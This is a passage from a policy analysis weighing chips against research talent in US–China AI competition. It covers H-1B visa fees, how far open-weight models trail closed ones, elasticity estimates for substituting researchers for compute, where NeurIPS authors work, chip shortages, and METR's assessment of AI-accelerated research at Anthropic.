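Oschinski et al. say that many foreign-born inventors hesitate to start companies in defense-related fields because they don't know how these rules apply to them, even when they invented the technology themselves. Their comment gives no figures on how many companies the US has lost this way. They ask for clear guidance, including on when foreign nationals can apply for an export license. Such guidance would remove some of the deterrent without giving anyone access to technology the rules now deny them.

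Recruiting foreign researchers is harder to reconcile with security. The Institute for Progress pointed out that foreign nationals had already stolen trade secrets from leading AI labs, and it wanted the government to help screen staff at the most important data centers. It also wanted to recruit top researchers from around the world. Anyone who came from a Chinese lab would be both a valuable recruit and a security concern. Screening people individually can serve both aims, but slow or unpredictable checks would drive some good candidates to other countries.

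The compute strategy sharpens this conflict. A lead in chips grows only if American labs can keep their discoveries from spreading, which is a reason for stricter security. But labs need talented people to make those discoveries, and many of those people are foreign.

### US immigration policy in late 2026

In September 2025 the Trump administration tried to make H-1B visas much more expensive by imposing a $100,000 fee on new visas for workers coming from abroad. It argued that employers had used the program to replace Americans with cheaper labor. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). The fee didn't apply to people already in the US on student visas, so it largely left out the route that most of the immigrant founders in CSET's study had taken.

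In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the $100,000 H-1B fee was an unlawful tax, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The administration still extended the fee for another year in September. On September 30 a judge in California also blocked it, because the agencies had not followed the required procedures. As of October 1 the government was not collecting the fee (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*).

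A separate proposal could affect AI researchers more. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts toward the annual limit, which is 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Foreign graduates of American universities would no longer be exempt from the charge. Most universities are exempt from the limit and wouldn't pay the fee for their own staff, which would give researchers another reason to stay in academia. Over a three-year visa, the fee comes to about $34,000 a year, which a leading AI company could afford much more easily than a startup. The proposal was still in formal rulemaking at the start of October.

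The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members use H-1B visas, opposes the proposed fee on them. Writing for the Chamber, Shen (2026) argues in *Comment to DHS’s NPRM Imposing Fee of $103,265 on All H-1B Visa* that foreign technical workers raise productivity and create jobs for Americans. Shen adds that, by DHS's own account, the original fee reduced H-1B petitions for workers applying from abroad by more than 90 percent.

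Much of that fall may have come from companies that do routine technology work. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Neither figure counts AI researchers separately, so the fee could have sharply reduced outsourcing while the leading labs lost few people.

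## What the evidence shows where the two views part

Chinese labs have strong researchers but much less compute than their American rivals, so they are a good test of whether talent can make up for a shortage of chips. If compute matters most, Chinese models should be well behind American ones.

### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts often measure the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each model's score on a common index and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier.

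Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so public scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. American labs may also have stronger unreleased models.

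All three estimates compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the US. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon can get far more chips than Moonshot, so plentiful compute doesn't guarantee a leading model, though Amazon may have used only a small part of its compute on Ergo.

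Even a gap of several months is small given the difference in compute. At fivefold growth a year, American labs had a tenth of their present training compute about 17 months ago. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the American labs' present compute would therefore be about 17 months behind if it used the methods they used at that time. Chinese labs must be using better methods than those, getting more compute than you would expect from the national totals, or learning from American models.

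Supporters of the talent argument can point to better methods. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Supporters of the compute argument can reply, as Anthropic does, that rented chips and distillation explain much of what Chinese labs have achieved.

Recent reporting gives Anthropic's explanation some support. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources said Z.AI had missed its November target for a larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. They also said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The November licensing rule may not cut off all of that compute.

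Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were no further behind at release than the last, because a model falls further behind each day until its successor appears. If Moonshot's models were always two months behind at release, the gap would grow to eight months with six months between releases, and to fourteen months with twelve. Other Chinese labs could fill some of that time with their own releases.

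Money may matter as well as chips and skill. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because labs need revenue to attract further investment. If a Chinese lab fell behind after losing its rented chips, that would be good evidence for the compute argument, but it would be weaker evidence for export controls if the lab lost the chips because it couldn't pay for them.

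### How well researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices.

Compute prices fell sharply relative to wages during this period, and labs used much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu use these changes to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means talent can replace compute fairly easily.

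But larger models also require larger experiments, so the cost of an experiment near the size of the best models rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity is about zero. By that estimate, more researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more experiments.

| Data used | Elasticity, counting raw compute | Elasticity, counting frontier-size experiments |
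|---|---|---|
| All four labs, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All four labs, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't really be negative, and Whitfill and Wu treat their main result of −0.10 as zero. They describe the raw-compute estimates as consistently showing substitutes, but a different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which slightly favors complements.

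The two main estimates imply very different outcomes. Suppose a country has as much talent as its rival but a tenth of the compute, and the formula gives both inputs equal weight. At an elasticity of 2.58, the country would produce 46 percent of its rival's research output, and it could catch up with about two and a half times its rival's talent. At an elasticity of zero, it would produce 10 percent, and adding talent would not help.

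The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and applied it to every lab in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong." Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they treat all workers as equally skilled. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a few exceptional researchers could save a lab a great deal of compute.

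### Where the top researchers work

By one common measure, China now has more top AI researchers than the US. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) looked at people with papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent.

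NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers, and researchers traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of those authors (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The career histories came from profiles that authors fill in themselves. If authors in one country were more likely to complete their profiles, each country's share could be off by several points.

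An earlier study from the same think tank, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), covers a longer period. Its figures for 2019 and 2022 come from smaller samples of NeurIPS authors, and its 2022 figures differ somewhat from the newer study's.

| Conference year | Source | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 59% | 11% |
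| 2022 | Sheehan and Zhuang | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 34% | 41% |

The number of researchers in the US can grow even as the American share falls. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, when it accepted 1,428. Unless the number of authors per paper fell a lot, the number working in the US roughly doubled over that period. The conference's growth also means that having a paper accepted is a less selective measure of top talent than it was.

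China gained because it educates more of the authors and because more of the authors it educates now work there. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 percent between 2022 and 2025. If almost everyone working in China also studied there, the share of Chinese-educated authors who work there rose from about 59 to 71 percent.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had studied as undergraduates in China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. America's problem is more that it attracts a smaller share of the next generation than that it is losing established Chinese researchers. The study followed people established by 2019, so it can't show whether students who arrived later will stay.

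The few who leave can matter a great deal, but a count of researchers gives every author the same weight. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

*DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), a Hoover Institution study of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, seems to point the other way, but it can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in the US is to return. It found that 70.3 percent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The researchers drew their sample from people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so they were bound to find many who had gone back.

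It is more useful for showing who builds a leading Chinese model. The 80 contributors who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most now work in China. But an earlier brief from Stanford HAI, an AI institute, found that only about a quarter of DeepSeek's authors had ever had an American affiliation. China can therefore train most of the people it needs at home, and American visa restrictions would do little to stop it.

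By one count, the US still attracts far more AI researchers from China than it loses to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way. The count seems to compare foreign researchers in each country, which would leave out Chinese researchers who returned home. It shows that China has trouble recruiting foreigners, but this matters less to a country that educates more than half of the conference's authors.

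None of these studies counts the staff of the leading labs in both countries. Peking and Tsinghua universities ranked first and second as employers in the 2025 conference data, whereas Google ranked first in 2022. Part of that change could be due to companies becoming more secretive and publishing less. The data include students with one accepted paper but omit researchers who design frontier models and never publish.

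Researchers do move between frontier labs. KrASIA reported that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, had joined the Chinese company Tencent. But examples like this can't show which way most frontier researchers are moving.

The Carnegie Endowment calls competition over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent." China leads in conference authors but still trails in models. If talent alone decided the competition, that lead should soon give China the best models. Its continued lag suggests that chips are holding it back, that conference authors are a poor guide to frontier talent, or both.

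### What is scarce inside the US

American companies are also short of chips. The think tank CNAS concluded in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) that chip production had become the tightest limit on building more compute and would remain so at least through the end of 2026. In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit had been electricity for data centers.

TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could supply. Customers have booked its most advanced production lines through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they feared that demand for AI would collapse and leave them with factories they didn't need.

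Prices also point to a shortage. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but in May 2026 an Nvidia H100, introduced in 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Some manufacturing capacity wasn't available at any price because other customers had reserved it under long contracts.

The chip shortage weakens the case for putting power first, because more electricity doesn't help without chips to use it. But new power projects take years, and the limit could change again before they finish. CNAS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the bottleneck "goes back and forth."

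The case for export controls is also stronger when chip factories are full. Cutting a rival's chips can then help the leader produce more, which it didn't in the simple example of a leader and its rival. In March 2026, after uncertainty over regulation stalled sales to China, Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to newer chips for American customers.

Something similar may now be happening with rented chips. In November, The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October. Such a small and recent fall could have other causes.

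But a limit on building compute isn't necessarily the main limit on AI progress. CNAS compared chips with power, memory and other data center needs, but not with researchers. A company could badly need chips to serve its customers while its research teams were short of good people.

Evidence on researchers is harder to interpret, and the national pay figures stop in 2019. Whitfill and Wu found that wages at four leading labs rose a great deal relative to the price of compute through 2024, but this largely reflects better chips, which make each calculation cheaper even when chips are scarce. China also shows some sign of a talent shortage. According to Stan, AI and chip companies there are giving engineers shares to keep them.

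The chip shortage is therefore much better documented than any shortage of researchers. It probably affects universities most, since they can't outbid large companies. CNAS points out that the National AI Research Resource received $30 million for fiscal year 2026, while the largest technology companies planned to invest about $690 billion. Academics who told CSET in 2022 that they needed people more than chips might answer differently now.

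### AI systems that do research

If AI systems can do research, a lab can get more research labor by running more chips. The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

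METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times for Anthropic, but including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which is different from AI doing 80 percent of the research. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

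The extra AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, which makes compute even more valuable. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and labor are complements, then with a fixed stock of chips, adding AI researchers can't keep speeding up progress unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible.

Chinese labs can also use AI systems as researchers, but only as many as their chips can run. If AI takes over more research, China's large supply of human researchers will probably become less of an advantage.

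People could still be the bottleneck for work that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets each chip do more research from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. The distinction matters because tasks in the paper's model are complements, so a shortage of labor for one holds back the rest. The model leaves out the compute that labs need for training and experiments.

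If a project needs 100 hours of work and AI can do 80 of them, the same staff could finish up to five times as many projects, given enough chips. Running more AI researchers would not raise that limit. Each additional person would make five times as many projects possible as before. AI could therefore make human researchers more valuable for a while, even as it reduced the number needed for each project.

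The tasks AI does well suggest that the skills most likely to stay scarce are those hardest to specify and check, such as choosing which problems to work on, deciding whether an ambiguous result is real, and judging whether an expensive training run is worth attempting. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on those tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. If it doesn't, the US would gain more from recruiting a few people with excellent judgment than from training many more people to do routine technical work.

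Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic still depends on such people. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of it.
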